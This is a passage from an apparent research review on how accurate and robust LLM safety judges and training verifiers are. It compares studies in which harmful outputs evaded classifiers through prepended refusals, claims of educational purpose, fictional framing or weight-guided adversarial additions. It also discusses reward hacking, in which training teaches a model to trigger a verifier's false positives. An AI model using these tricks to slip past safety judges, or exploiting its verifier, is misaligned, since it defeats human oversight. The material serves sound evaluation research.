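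The judges ranked differently again when the outputs' style was changed. Rewriting the outputs as stories tripled the HarmBench classifier's misses, from 6 to 18, while LLaMA Guard 3 missed one fewer. News style lowered the HarmBench classifier's F1 to 0.77 and changed the other judges' scores by at most 0.01. Bullet points slightly improved all four. The judge most robust to inserted refusals was one of the two least robust to stories, so a robustness ranking depends on which manipulation is used.

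The clean scores may overstate how accurate some of these judges are. The test set was public before the developers of WildGuard, LLaMA Guard 3 and ShieldGemma released their models, so some of the models may have been trained on it or on similar data, as Eiras and colleagues point out. The HarmBench classifier may also have an advantage, because some of the outputs come from HarmBench. The researchers give no error bars, and with 50 outputs in each class, a difference of two or three points in F1 is weak evidence that one judge is better than another.

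### Why refusals fooled WildGuard but not the HarmBench classifier

The two judges' training offers a plausible explanation. *WildGuard* (2024), the paper that introduced the judge, describes a model that answers three questions at once: whether the request is harmful, whether the response is harmful, and whether the response is a refusal. It detected refusals 21.2 percent better than the strongest open alternative. But Feng and colleagues found that its training data labelled every refusal of a harmful request "unharmful". Several paragraphs of refusal therefore gave WildGuard a lot of the kind of text it had learned to associate with safety.

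The HarmBench classifier's developers trained it on the very combination that WildGuard's data lacked. HarmBench is a benchmark for comparing attacks on language models, and its developers needed a judge to count which attacks succeeded. *HarmBench* (2024) describes how they built one:

1. They used templates to draw 10,000 to 15,000 outputs from a pool of chat models. Some templates told the model to refuse first and then comply. Others asked for a harmful answer with a warning attached, or for only part of the answer.
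2. GPT-4 labelled the outputs, and the developers compared its labels with those of the current classifier.
3. They added the disagreements to the training data, retrained the classifier from its original starting point, and repeated the process 15 times.

The developers also tested the classifier on a separate set of outputs that began with a refusal and then gave the harmful answer. It labelled 95.7 percent of them correctly. The original Llama Guard, an earlier version of the model that Eiras's team tested, got 50.8 percent right.

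So the HarmBench classifier resists refusals partly because it had seen similar outputs in training. That is useful if this kind of manipulation is expected, but it gives little reason to expect resistance to other kinds. The classifier's results on stories and very long additions suggest that the protection was narrow. Its clean F1 of 0.84 did not show this resistance or its limits.

### One classifier against three prompted models

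Gao compared the HarmBench classifier with three small general-purpose models: Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini and two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. Each general model got a short prompt asking whether a response complied with a harmful request. The test set had 596 outputs, more than Eiras's team used. Three annotators labeled each output, and the majority label counted.

Gao then took each judge's true positives and added one of four things: an opening refusal, friendly but irrelevant text before and after, a claim of educational purpose, or a fictional frame. The harmful text did not change. A verdict counted as flipped if at least one of the four changed it. The table also gives an F1 under attack, calculated with the formula from the previous section and assuming that false positives stay constant.

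| Judge | Precision | Recall | Clean F1 | True positives | Flip rate | F1 under attack (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 0.899 | about 263 | 3.4% | 0.88 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.810 | 0.648 | 0.720 | 175 | 57% | 0.39 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.940 | 0.174 | 0.294 | 47 | 83% | 0.06 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.889 | 0.059 | 0.111 | 16 | 100% | 0.00 |

The judges rank in the same order by clean F1 and by robustness. At face value, this supports the idea that a more accurate judge is harder to manipulate, but there are several reasons for caution.

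The two Qwen models hardly ever answered "yes". About 270 of the outputs were harmful, but the larger model flagged only 50 outputs and the smaller one 18. Their high precision and very low recall are what we'd expect if their threshold for flagging was too high. If so, many of their true positives may have been close calls that almost any change could reverse. The results for the friendly, irrelevant text also suggest this, since it flipped 47 percent of the larger model's true positives and 69 percent of the smaller one's.

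If so, a single cause, possibly the prompt, could have produced both the low F1 and the high flip rate. Gao did not tune the prompts and accepts that their wording may explain part of the low recall. A better prompt, or a lower threshold for answering "yes", might have improved both figures. Gao's program recorded the probability of each answer, so someone could repeat the comparison at a threshold that gives all the judges similar recall. Until then, the results for the two Qwen models are better evidence about judges that barely work than about judges a developer would seriously consider.

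The two Qwen models' flip rates are also based on small counts. All 16 of the smaller model's true positives flipped, but with so few cases the true rate could be around 80 percent. The larger model flipped on 39 of 47, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 70 to 91 percent. These ranges overlap, so the order of the two models could be due to chance, but the gap between them and the classifier is too large for chance to explain. Each judge's flip rate also covers only the harmful outputs it had caught, so the four rates describe different sets of outputs.

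The test set also favoured the classifier. Gao used the validation set that HarmBench's developers had used to track the classifier's accuracy throughout the 15 rounds of training. The developers had also tuned GPT-4's labelling prompts so that its labels would agree with the human labels in this set. The classifier's F1 of 0.899 is therefore probably higher than it would be on outputs not used in its development. It scored 0.84 on the outputs that Eiras's team used.

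Gao ran compressed versions of all four models so they would fit on a free graphics processor. The compressed classifier reproduced 98.7 percent of the original classifier's verdicts. Gao reports no such check for the three general models, so compression may have caused some of their errors.

### Attacking the classifier through its weights

With a flip rate of 3.4 percent, the HarmBench classifier seems almost immune to manipulation. Gao first tried to raise the rate by searching a fixed library of additions, using the classifier's own probabilities to guide the search. This flipped only one of 15 verdicts.

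The attack described earlier, which used the classifier's weights, did far better, flipping 21 of 30 confident verdicts (70 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 54 to 86 percent). In the other nine cases, the classifier still put the probability of harm between 0.93 and 1.0, so the attack had hardly changed its output. But the search was short for an attack of this kind, and Gao treats 70 percent as a lower bound.

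If the same share of all the classifier's true positives flipped, its F1 would fall from 0.90 to about 0.39, which is also what the formula gives for Phi-3.5-mini under the fixed list. The classifier's advantage over Phi therefore holds against someone who tries a few standard additions, but could disappear against someone who has the classifier's weights. Gao did not run this attack on the three general models, whose weights are also public, so the study doesn't show which kind of judge resists it better.

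HarmBench's developers had anticipated a related problem. Some attack methods submit many attempts to a judge and keep those it counts as successful, which can exploit the judge's errors. The developers therefore released a second classifier for use during the search, built from a different base model and half of the training data. *HarmBench* forbids optimising directly against the main classifier. This rule can protect the benchmark if users follow it, but it won't stop an attacker from optimising against a judge.

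### Did the altered outputs stay harmful?

The attacks in both studies left the harmful passages unchanged, so the correct labels probably stayed the same. However, presenting a passage as fiction or educational material could in principle change how a reader interprets it.

Gao checked whether the flipped outputs were still harmful by having two annotators independently label a random sample of 80 as harmful, not harmful or unsure. They agreed on 75. After a review of the five disagreements, Gao concluded that all 80 outputs still contained the harmful content. In two of the five, the opening refusal had misled one of the annotators, much as it had misled the judges.

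The audit makes it unlikely that many of the flips were correct changes of verdict. If even 5 percent of flipped outputs had become harmless, there would be less than a 2 percent chance that a random sample of 80 contained none of them. But nearly all the outputs the annotators saw were harmful, so someone who called every output harmful would have produced the same result. In a calibration round before the audit, the annotators recognised 12 of 12 and 11 of 12 harmful examples, but Gao does not say how they did on safe ones. Better evidence that the flips were mistakes is that the flipped outputs still contained the harmful text word for word.

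For their three attacks, Eiras and colleagues relied on the same reasoning and collected new labels only for the restyled outputs.

### Why the two studies point in different directions

The HarmBench classifier is the only judge in both studies, and it resisted moderate additions of text in both. It ranked third of four by clean F1 in the study by Eiras and colleagues, but first of four in Gao's. Because the two studies compared it with different judges, its robustness counts as evidence against a link between F1 and robustness in the first study and as evidence for one in the second.

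Eiras's team compared four models trained for the same task. Three were reasonably good at it, with clean F1 between 0.84 and 0.93. Among these, robustness seems to have depended on details of training, such as whether the data included harmful answers that open with a refusal. Gao's judges had clean F1 from 0.11 to 0.90 and were of different kinds. Three were small general models given a brief, untuned prompt. A model that can barely do the task is likely to have both a low F1 and unstable verdicts, which creates a correlation between F1 and stability that need not exist among competent judges.

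The manipulations also differed. WildGuard and ShieldGemma failed when the researchers added several paragraphs of refusal, while Gao's additions were mostly a sentence or two. Gao also counted a verdict as flipped if any of four additions changed it, which is a harsher test than applying one at a time. Gao tested neither WildGuard nor LLaMA Guard 3, so we don't know how they would have done in that comparison.

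The comparison by Eiras's team is more relevant to a developer choosing between two judges that both work well, and in that comparison the clean ranking did not help show which judges were harder to manipulate. Gao's result is more relevant to someone deciding whether to replace a judge that misses most harmful outputs. Each study compared four judges, which is too few to estimate how strongly F1 and robustness are correlated in general.

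### A larger test with newer judges

Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Style Over Substance*, ran a similar experiment on newer judges and more outputs. They took 300 harmful replies and 300 refusals from a public collection of attacks on four language models. They then added short texts that made the harmful replies sound safe and the refusals sound dangerous. They used nine such texts and left the original replies unchanged.

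The researchers also measured how often judges changed their verdict when given exactly the same input twice, a control that the other two studies lack. A flip rate below this noise level is no evidence that the manipulation did anything. The table gives results for the two most effective additions to harmful replies and leaves out a simple keyword matcher that the researchers included as a baseline.

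| Judge | Refusal, then the harmful reply | Claim of educational purpose | Noise level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, general prompt | 19.9% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini, content-only prompt | 1.7% | 0.0% | 0.5% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 3.5% | 3.5% | 4.8% |
| Qwen-Plus | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.4% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 8.3% | 12.3% | 0.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 0.3% | 0.3% | 1.5% |

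The attacks changed few verdicts for most judges. The exceptions, GPT-4o-mini and Llama Guard 4, were vulnerable to different attacks. Adding a refusal to the start of harmful replies flipped 58 of GPT-4o-mini's 291 correct verdicts, while adding a claim of educational purpose flipped almost none. On Llama Guard 4, the educational claim worked better than the refusal, flipping 34 of 277 verdicts. Repeating the judgment did not help much, since 11.9 percent of Llama Guard 4's verdicts flipped in all three runs on the altered replies.

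Zhou and colleagues do not report clean F1, but they report how often the judges agreed on unaltered replies. GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same verdict on 94.2 percent of them, more than any other pair, so their clean scores cannot be very different. Adding a refusal to the start of a reply flipped 19.9 percent of GPT-4o-mini's correct verdicts and 0.4 percent of Claude's. This is a real instance of the problem that the previous section constructed artificially.

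The two rows for GPT-4o-mini differ only in the instructions. The general prompt already told the judge to look at content rather than tone, and to count a refusal followed by harmful detail as unsafe. A shorter prompt that asked only whether specific, usable harmful content was present cut the flip rate from 19.9 to 1.7 percent. Gao's flip rates for prompted models came from untuned prompts, so they could be quite different under another prompt.

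Some of the additions backfired. A closing lecture about the dangers of the content led Llama Guard 4 to flag 16 harmful replies it had missed before, and it still caught every harmful reply it had flagged before. GPT-4o-mini's errors clustered by subject. The opening refusal flipped 46 percent of its verdicts on disinformation and none of its 17 on malware. The researchers suggest that a framing sentence blends into prose more easily than into code. An overall flip rate, like an overall F1, can hide differences of this size.

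A refusal or a claim of educational purpose is arguably more than a matter of style, because it adds a statement that might bear on the verdict. Zhou and colleagues separate these additions from pure commentary, such as a disclaimer. Commentary flipped only about 2 percent of correct verdicts for GPT-4o-mini and Llama Guard 4, while additions that made a claim flipped 5 to 6 percent, so most of the effect comes from the claims. But a false claim doesn't make the harmful instructions beside it harmless, and the annotators found the original content intact in every reply in a sample of 145 altered ones.

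The annotators also checked 100 flipped verdicts and confirmed that the judge was wrong in 90. In the other ten, the benchmark had mislabeled the reply as a refusal when it contained usable harmful content. An automatic classifier had assigned the labels, and the annotators disagreed with about 8 percent of them. The replies came from models two generations old, and about 60 percent of the replies stopped mid-sentence.

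### Are dedicated classifiers harder to manipulate than prompted models?

Gao recommends dedicated classifiers over prompted models for scoring attacks. Eiras and colleagues reach a similar conclusion based on Selene Mini, a general-purpose judge. Its F1 was 0.90 on clean outputs, higher than the HarmBench classifier's, but fell to 0.10 when the outputs contained a request for a safe verdict.

Selene Mini missed 90 percent of the harmful outputs, but it also flagged 90 percent of the safe ones. If it had simply obeyed the request for a safe verdict, it would have called everything safe. The request may have confused the meaning of "yes" and "no" in the judge's answer, so that Selene Mini still distinguished the outputs about as well as before but reported its verdicts the wrong way round. The failure is just as bad for anyone who relies on the verdicts. But if this explanation is right, the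 weakness is in how the judge reports its answer, and we would learn little from it about how well the judge recognises harm.

Selene Mini, the general model, resisted the refusal manipulations better than some of the specialists did. When harmful outputs had refusals both before and after them, Selene Mini missed 42 percent. Among the specialists, LLaMA Guard 3 missed 28 percent, ShieldGemma missed 90 percent, and WildGuard missed all of them.

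The newer judges divide in the same way. Among the dedicated safety models, Zhou and colleagues found a clear weakness in Llama Guard 4 and none above the noise level in gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. Among the prompted models, Claude Haiku 4.5 did better than Llama Guard 4, while GPT-4o-mini did better or worse than Llama Guard 4 depending on the prompt. The differences within each family are as large as those between them. The two families are also harder to tell apart now, because gpt-oss-safeguard-20b is a specialised model that takes its safety policy as written instructions and reasons before it answers.

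A dedicated classifier is still a reasonable default when the alternative is a small general model with an untested prompt, which is the comparison Gao made. In other cases, knowing that a judge is dedicated predicts little about its robustness. The exact instructions in its prompt and whether its training included outputs like the manipulated ones seem to matter more. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *Same Attack, Different Judge* that a judge's robustness also varied with the task.

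### Frontier models as judges

None of the judges above is among the strongest models of 2026. Gao's general models have at most 7 billion parameters, and Zhou and colleagues used each company's small or mid-sized models to save money. Most of the other prompted models in the same experiment did not share GPT-4o-mini's weakness to an opening refusal, so it would be wrong to assume that a frontier model does.

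The closest evidence on newer models comes from a different task, checking the actions of AI agents. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026) tested guards on this task while varying the language of the user's request. The two most accurate guards, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, had balanced accuracies of 0.983 and 0.958. Their verdicts were also stable, with the change of language flipping at most 1.1 percent of them after adjustment for the flips that a placebo change produced.

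A control experiment explains Gemini's result in the language test. When the researchers removed the user's request, Gemini returned the same verdict in all 3,660 comparisons. It was judging from the record of the agent's actions, so no change to the request could have had much effect. To change its verdict, an attacker would have to alter that record, which the language test did not do.

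## Does a validated F1 hold when outputs change but nobody targets the judge?

Most jailbreak attacks target the model under test, and their designers may never think about the judge. But an attack can change how the outputs are written, and so can switching to a newer model. Several studies find that this kind of distribution shift makes judges less accurate. In the most extreme result, accuracy fell close to chance, though much of that drop may come from how the researchers chose which outputs to label.

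### Why shift and manipulation need separate tests

Someone who manipulates a judge wants one particular error, such as a harmful output that passes as safe, and can repeat whatever produces it. When outputs shift naturally, nobody chooses which errors become more common, so misses and false alarms can both rise, and a misleading cue does damage only as often as it occurs naturally. The judge with a secret string, described earlier, would do well on any test of natural shift because ordinary outputs never contain the string. Conversely, a judge may lose accuracy on a new model's answers simply because their mistakes are subtler, which gives an attacker no method for flipping a verdict.

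Eiras and colleagues tested judges against both style changes and attacks, and the judge whose performance dropped most under style changes was not the one that failed completely under attack. A study of changes in ordinary outputs can show that a validation score is out of date, but it provides little evidence about what an adversary could do. Attack studies are equally limited as evidence of how a judge will perform on next year's ordinary outputs.

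### Judges age as models change

Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, measured how judges perform when the outputs change but nobody is trying to fool them. They collected solutions to olympiad-style maths problems from four weaker models, which solved 17 to 26 percent of the problems on a single try, and five stronger ones, which solved 42 to 50 percent. Each test item paired a right and a wrong solution from the same model, and the judge had to pick the right one. The researchers trained nine judges on the weaker models' solutions, using three base models and three training methods. All nine were less accurate on the stronger models' solutions.

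Even if stronger models' solutions are harder to judge, that can't be the whole explanation, because judges trained on those solutions did better on them, by up to 7.6 percentage points. Eight of those nine judges also did worse on the weaker models' solutions than on the stronger models', the opposite of what we'd expect if only difficulty mattered.

A judge's errors can also differ between models without much effect on F1. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, write the jailbreak success rate that a judge will report, on average, as

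reported rate = recall × α + FPR × (1 − α),

where α is the true rate. In their example, attacks truly succeed half the time against each of two models, and the judge is 80 percent accurate on both. Yet it reports a success rate of 46 percent for one model and 60 percent for the other. These figures imply a recall of 76 percent and a false positive rate of 16 percent on the first model's outputs, and 90 and 30 percent on the second's. The judge's F1 would be 0.79 on one and 0.82 on the other. Anyone who saw those two scores would think that the judge transfers well, and would then wrongly conclude that the first model is much safer.

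In practice, a judge's accuracy can vary with the model whose outputs it is judging. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a case where judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe behaviours for harm, an error they rarely made on other models. In *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of attacks spread over several turns, a GPT-based judge agreed with people especially poorly on outputs from DeepSeek and Qwen3 models. For two of these models, the success rates given by two newer judges differed by about 30 percent.

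Judges can also undercount harmful compliance. *The Missing Compliance Class* (2026) reports that every judge it tested with 7 to 9 billion parameters did so, in the worst case more than twentyfold. One small judge found no compliance in a set of outputs where people and larger judges found plenty. Judges can become unreliable even if the model producing the outputs stays the same. *Judge Reliability Harness* tested four judges on four benchmarks and found none that stayed reliable throughout when formatting, wording or length changed.

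### Near-chance accuracy in *A Coin Flip for Safety*

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) makes the most striking claim about shift. The study used five methods to put 100 harmful requests from HarmBench to four open models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. The first was to ask repeatedly. The second searched for a string to append to the request, and the third did the same using a judge's score as a guide. In the fourth, another model kept rewriting the request. The fifth, best-of-N, made small random changes to the request and sampled up to 10,000 outputs.

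People then rated outputs from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the researchers counted 3 and above as harmful. The ratings measure willingness to comply, so instructions that would never work can still count as harmful. The researchers reviewed 90 of the hired labellers' assignments and agreed with 95 percent of the harmful-or-harmless verdicts.

Some of the paper's figures conflict. One passage in the March 2026 version gives 6,442 labels, but the abstract gives 6,642, as does the abstract of *A Coin Flip for Safety* in the ICML conference listing. The larger number is also the sum of the researchers' 2,370 labels and the hired labellers' 4,272. A more important error is that the paper describes 1,437 harmful outputs as 78 percent of the total and 5,205 harmless ones as 22 percent. The percentages are evidently swapped, and the correct order fits the paper's remark that outputs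 became scarcer toward the harmful end of the scale.

The researchers tested four judges (Aegis-Guard, JailJudge, LlamaGuard 3 and the HarmBench classifier) on a sample of 2,746 outputs, half harmful and half harmless for every pairing of model and attack. The paper gives the judges' average accuracy as 57 percent in one place and 53 percent in another. Guessing would get 50 percent. On direct requests, the HarmBench classifier correctly classified 45 percent of the outputs from one model and 58 percent of those from another.

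A badly placed threshold doesn't explain these results. The researchers also calculated the AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a judge scores a randomly chosen harmful output above a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is chance. For JailJudge on outputs from Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack.

### The outputs that nobody labelled

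Most attack attempts fail, and paying people to label thousands of refusals would have used up the budget. Schwinn and colleagues therefore ran another judge, StrongREJECT, over all the outputs and had people label only those it flagged. As a result, the test set contains only outputs that StrongREJECT flagged, whether correctly or not.

StrongREJECT itself would have an accuracy of exactly 50 percent and an F1 of 0.67 on the balanced set, because the set contains only outputs it flagged and half of them are harmless. It would get the same scores whether it was right about 60 percent of all attack outputs or 99 percent. Other judges that tend to make the same mistakes as StrongREJECT will also have an accuracy closer to 50 percent on this set than they would on all outputs.

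A made-up example shows how large the effect can be. Two judges score 1,000 harmful and 9,000 harmless outputs, and each catches 90 percent of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 10 percent of the rest. The first judge flags 900 of each kind, and people label only those 1,800. If the second judge flags 850 of those harmful outputs and 540 of those harmless ones, its accuracy is about 67 percent on the labelled set but 90 percent across all 10,000 outputs. The AUROC also falls, because the filter has removed the plain refusals that any decent judge would rank as safe.

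For this reason, we can't treat the gap between the study's accuracies and a validation F1 of 0.9 as a loss in performance. To measure that loss, the researchers would also have needed labels for a random sample of the unflagged outputs.

The results on direct requests also cast doubt on attacks as the main cause of low accuracy. These requests contain no adversarial text that could distort the output, so they should have been easier to judge if distorted writing were the main problem, but for Llama-3.1-8B they were among the hardest. The filter applied equally to all five methods, so it better explains why accuracy is low everywhere. The differences between models and attacks are harder to explain. Each of the 20 pairings has about 137 outputs, so a 13-point gap between two of them could be chance, particularly when we pick that gap out of many.

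In the study, people judged only 22 percent of the outputs that StrongREJECT flagged to be harmful. That is low enough to make a count of its flags meaningless to red-teamers in this setting, though it isn't StrongREJECT's general precision, because the sample doesn't reflect the normal mix of attacks. The other four judges could barely tell its correct flags from its false alarms. On some requests the judges agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong, so a second, similar judge is a poor check on the first.

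### How repeated sampling collects false positives

Red-teamers often apply a filter of this kind without meaning to. They sample many outputs for each request and count the attack as successful if the judge flags any of them. If a model never produces harmful output, and the judge has a false positive rate of 1 percent with independent errors, the judge will flag at least one output for 10 percent of requests after ten samples and for 63 percent after a hundred. Nobody has attacked the judge and its F1 is the same as before, but counting any flagged output as a success selects for the judge's false positives.

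*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) describes an extreme case. The researchers sampled 100 answers to each of 50 harmful requests and used a crude judge that counted any answer without a familiar refusal phrase as a success. The judge reported success on all 50 requests, but manual inspection found a success rate of about 42 percent. Some of the false successes were incoherent text that contained words from the request.

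Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, explain why the flags that take longest to find are the least trustworthy. Their case is a verifier that checks maths solutions. Let α be the share of a model's solutions to a problem that are right, and ε the verifier's false positive rate. If the verifier accepts every right solution, the share it accepts is

ρ = α + (1 − α)ε,

and the share of accepted solutions that are wrong is (1 − α)ε / ρ. Now consider a problem where only one solution in *N* gets accepted, so that ρ = 1/*N*. Substituting this gives

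share of accepted solutions that are wrong = (*N* − 1)ε / (1 − ε).

If a verifier has a false positive rate of 5 percent, about 5 percent of the solutions it accepts are wrong when it accepts half of all attempts, 37 percent when it accepts one in eight, and 79 percent when it accepts one in sixteen. When it accepts one in twenty, every accepted solution is wrong. The share of wrong solutions rises even though the verifier is equally good throughout, because harder problems leave fewer correct solutions for it to accept.

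Human experts checked this prediction on a sample of accepted solutions. They judged 28 percent to be false positives when the model had needed two attempts, 35 percent when it had needed three or four, and 49 percent when it had needed five to eight. The share rose with the number of attempts, as predicted, but less steeply than the formula implies, probably because the false positive rate varies from problem to problem. Two language models rechecked the same solutions. One found about half as many false positives as the experts did, and the other found about a quarter as many.

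Best-of-N is the attack most exposed to this effect in the study by Schwinn and colleagues. In one comparison, it had the highest reported success rate but the lowest once the researchers corrected for false flags.

Some of the same researchers had earlier reached a less worrying conclusion. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Beyer, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) reports that the judge's flags were right only 59 percent of the time in one group of outputs and 54 percent in another. Yet false positives often affected repeated sampling less than single attempts, because most runs contained several harmful outputs. If each flag has a 54 percent chance of being right, five independent flags give a 98 percent chance that at least one is right. Errors on the same request probably share a cause, which would make the true figure lower.

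The two findings are compatible because repeated sampling is fairly reliable for a model that often complies but misleading for a model that rarely does, such as a well-defended one. Some late successes are real, though, so even a perfect judge would report more requests succeeding as the number of tries grows. Chouldechova and colleagues calculate that a request with a true success rate of 1 in 100 tries has a 98 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 392.

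### Two encoders that F1 ranks the wrong way round

*Do Encoders Suffice?*, a study by the consultancy PwC (Jeon, Medler and colleagues, 2026), shows how a single F1 score can mislead when the data shifts, even when the researchers report the errors separately. The researchers asked whether small encoders could replace language-model judges. An encoder takes in a whole text at once and returns a label, while a decoder, the kind of model behind chatbots, produces its answer more slowly, one word fragment at a time. On the same hardware, the smaller of two encoders handled up to 245 conversations a second, while Llama Guard 4, a decoder, handled about one.

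The researchers trained the encoders on the majority votes of seven judges, then tested them on 42,899 outputs from four recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The requests came from two benchmarks kept out of training. The table compares the encoders, which have 150 million and 400 million parameters, with four of the language-model judges. The last column covers only outputs on which the judges largely agreed, and its ranges reflect two versions of each encoder.

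| Judge | F1 | Positives missed | Outputs flagged | F1 on agreed cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AILuminate judge | 0.767 | 21% | 5.1% | 0.968 |
| SorryBench judge | 0.706 | 11% | 7.3% | 0.982 |
| Smaller encoder | 0.547 | 42% | 4.8% | 0.80–0.85 |
| Larger encoder | 0.449 | 15% | 13.4% | 0.85–0.90 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.385 | 66% | 3.5% | 0.499 |
| Claude judge | 0.319 | 0.6% | 25.1% | 0.999 |

The smaller encoder has a higher F1 than the larger one but misses nearly three times as many positives. Llama Guard 4 misses two-thirds of them and still ranks above the Claude judge, which misses almost none. This happens because the published rates imply that only about 5 percent of the test outputs were labeled harmful, so false alarms dominate F1. If the test set were split evenly between harmful and harmless outputs and each encoder's error rates stayed the same, the formula from the first section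 would give an F1 of 0.72 for the smaller encoder and 0.87 for the larger.

The labels are a bigger problem. They come from the two benchmarks and describe the requests, and nobody labelled the responses. If a model refuses a harmful request, its refusal is still labelled "harmful", so a judge that correctly calls the refusal safe is scored as having missed a harmful output. A judge could do well on such labels by recognising dangerous topics. Most requests in the two benchmarks are also harmful, so it is hard to see how only 5 percent of outputs could be positive, and the paper's account of its labels may be incomplete. Until someone labels the responses, the miss rates may not show how much harmful output each judge lets through.

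With that caution, the results by attack suggest that the same shift in outputs badly hurt the smaller encoder, which had the better F1, and left the larger one unaffected. The smaller encoder missed 31 percent of positives from single requests and 51 percent from decomposition, where the attacker splits a harmful request into innocent-looking parts and has the model combine the answers. The encoder gets only the final exchange, so the parts that would reveal the purpose are missing. The larger encoder missed 13 percent from single requests and 12 percent from decomposition.

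On the agreed cases, every judge's F1 rises, and the larger encoder overtakes the smaller one when both had the same training. Jeon and colleagues conclude that noisy labels had limited the encoders more than their design had. Noise probably plays a part, but agreement also selects easy cases, and the encoders had learned from the votes of the same judges whose agreement defines the subset. The language-model judges also cannot raise a false alarm on this subset, so their precision is necessarily 100 percent. That is how the Claude judge's F1 rises from 0.319 to 0.999 although the judge is unchanged. Most judges looked excellent on these agreed cases, whereas the judges Schwinn's team tested looked very poor on outputs selected because one judge had flagged them.

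### Apologies, citations and answer order

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant studied judges that choose the safer of two outputs instead of labeling each one. Their work falls between shift and manipulation because they inserted misleading cues on purpose but chose cues that models also produce unprompted, such as the apologies described earlier.

Besides apologies, the researchers tested a made-up authoritative source, a friendly closing offer of more help, a longer rewording, and the order of the two answers. One test compared otherwise identical answers, as described earlier. In a more realistic test, the judge compared answers from two different models, and the researchers measured how much one model's win rate changed when they added the cue to all its answers.

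Apologies had much less effect in the realistic test. When two answers were identical except for an apology, GPT-4 Turbo had almost always preferred the apologetic one, but in the realistic test apologies moved its win rates by only 15 percentage points. A shift of that size is still enough to reverse many comparisons between models, so a model could look safer than its rival just because it apologises more. For five of the 11 judges, the shift was 10 to 15 points in the apologetic model's favour, and for Command R it was 8 points against.

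Answer order mattered most in the realistic test, moving Claude 3 Haiku's win rates by 29 points. An evaluator can largely cancel this effect by running each comparison in both orders. A false citation tended to count against an answer, by up to 8 points, while length and friendly closings hardly mattered.

Random variation doesn't explain shifts of this size. When the researchers repeated identical comparisons, individual verdicts changed up to 5.7 percent of the time, but win rates moved by less than one point. Newer judges are no more consistent on individual verdicts. When Li and colleagues resubmitted unchanged cases to a group of general-purpose judges that included GPT-6 Astra, 4.0 to 8.6 percent of the verdicts changed.

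The study also measured the judges' ordinary quality by how often each agreed with the majority of human annotators on 2,303 pairs of answers. This is a form of accuracy, used here because F1 doesn't suit a choice between two answers. Agreement ranged from 62 to 71 percent. Command R Plus, which came closest to ignoring every cue when the answers were identical, tied for the lowest agreement. Llama 3 70B had the highest agreement but favoured the apologetic copy by 66 percentage points.

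In the published figures for all 11 judges, agreement with people has a correlation of about 0.5 with the size of the apology bias on identical answers, so judges that agreed more tended to be more biased. The correlation falls to about 0.24 without Command R Plus, and it is about 0.15 in the realistic test. The judges all date from 2024 or earlier, and there are too few of them for any of these correlations to be reliably different from zero. The correlations are no evidence that choosing the judge that agreed most with people would have reduced the bias.

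## Does a more accurate verifier resist exploitation during training?

A more accurate verifier often resists exploitation better, but not reliably. When one verifier was far more accurate than another, models trained against the more accurate one usually exploited it less. But in one well-documented case, researchers fine-tuned a verifier, which raised both its precision and its recall. The model in training then learned to fool it, which had not happened with the original verifier. Whether a model can learn to cause a verifier's errors seems to matter more than how many errors the verifier makes.

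### How training makes rare errors common

The training runs in this section all use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) or a close variant. The model writes several answers to the same problem, and the verifier gives each a reward, usually 1 if it accepts the answer and 0 if it doesn't. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

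Suppose the model writes eight answers to a hard problem, all wrong, and the verifier accepts one by mistake. The average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the accepted answer has an advantage of about 2.6. If the verifier had accepted four of the eight, each accepted answer would have had an advantage of 1. Training therefore strongly reinforces a rare false positive, and on problems the model can't solve, false positives are the only answers it reinforces.

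If the verifier accepts a wrong answer because of a feature that the model can repeat, the next round of answers will contain more of that feature. For example, a model might give 300 right answers and 700 wrong ones. If the verifier's only flaw is that it accepts any answer with a certain feature, and only one wrong answer has it, the verifier's F1 is 0.998. If training then spreads the feature to all 700 wrong answers, the same verifier accepts all 1,000 answers and its F1 falls to 0.46.

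The training reward can't reveal this problem, because it rises whether the model is improving or cheating. Most of the studies below therefore score the answers a second time with a more trustworthy judge or an exact check, called an oracle, whose scores aren't used in training. Exploitation appears as a gap between the training reward and the oracle's score.

### Random errors mostly slow training down

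An error is random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is right or wrong, and systematic if its probability also depends on what the answer contains. A model can't learn to cause random errors, because nothing it writes makes them more likely.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show that when errors are random, a single number determines which way training goes. This is Youden's J, the true positive rate (another name for recall) minus the false positive rate:

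J = TPR − FPR = 1 − FNR − FPR.

If the verifier gives a reward of 1 to answers it accepts and 0 to those it rejects, the average reward is TPR for right answers and FPR for wrong ones, and J is the difference. A perfect verifier has a J of 1, and one that accepts answers by coin toss has a J of 0. J equals 2 × balanced accuracy − 1, so Judges A and B from the first section both have a J of 0.84.

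Let *p* be the probability that the model gets a particular problem wrong. In the simplest version of the theory, *p* changes during training as

d*p*/d*t* = −*η* (J/*σ*) *p*²(1 − *p*)²,

where *η* is the learning rate and *σ* is the standard deviation of the rewards. Apart from J, every factor is positive. So errors become rarer if J is positive, stay as common if J is zero, and become more common if J is negative.

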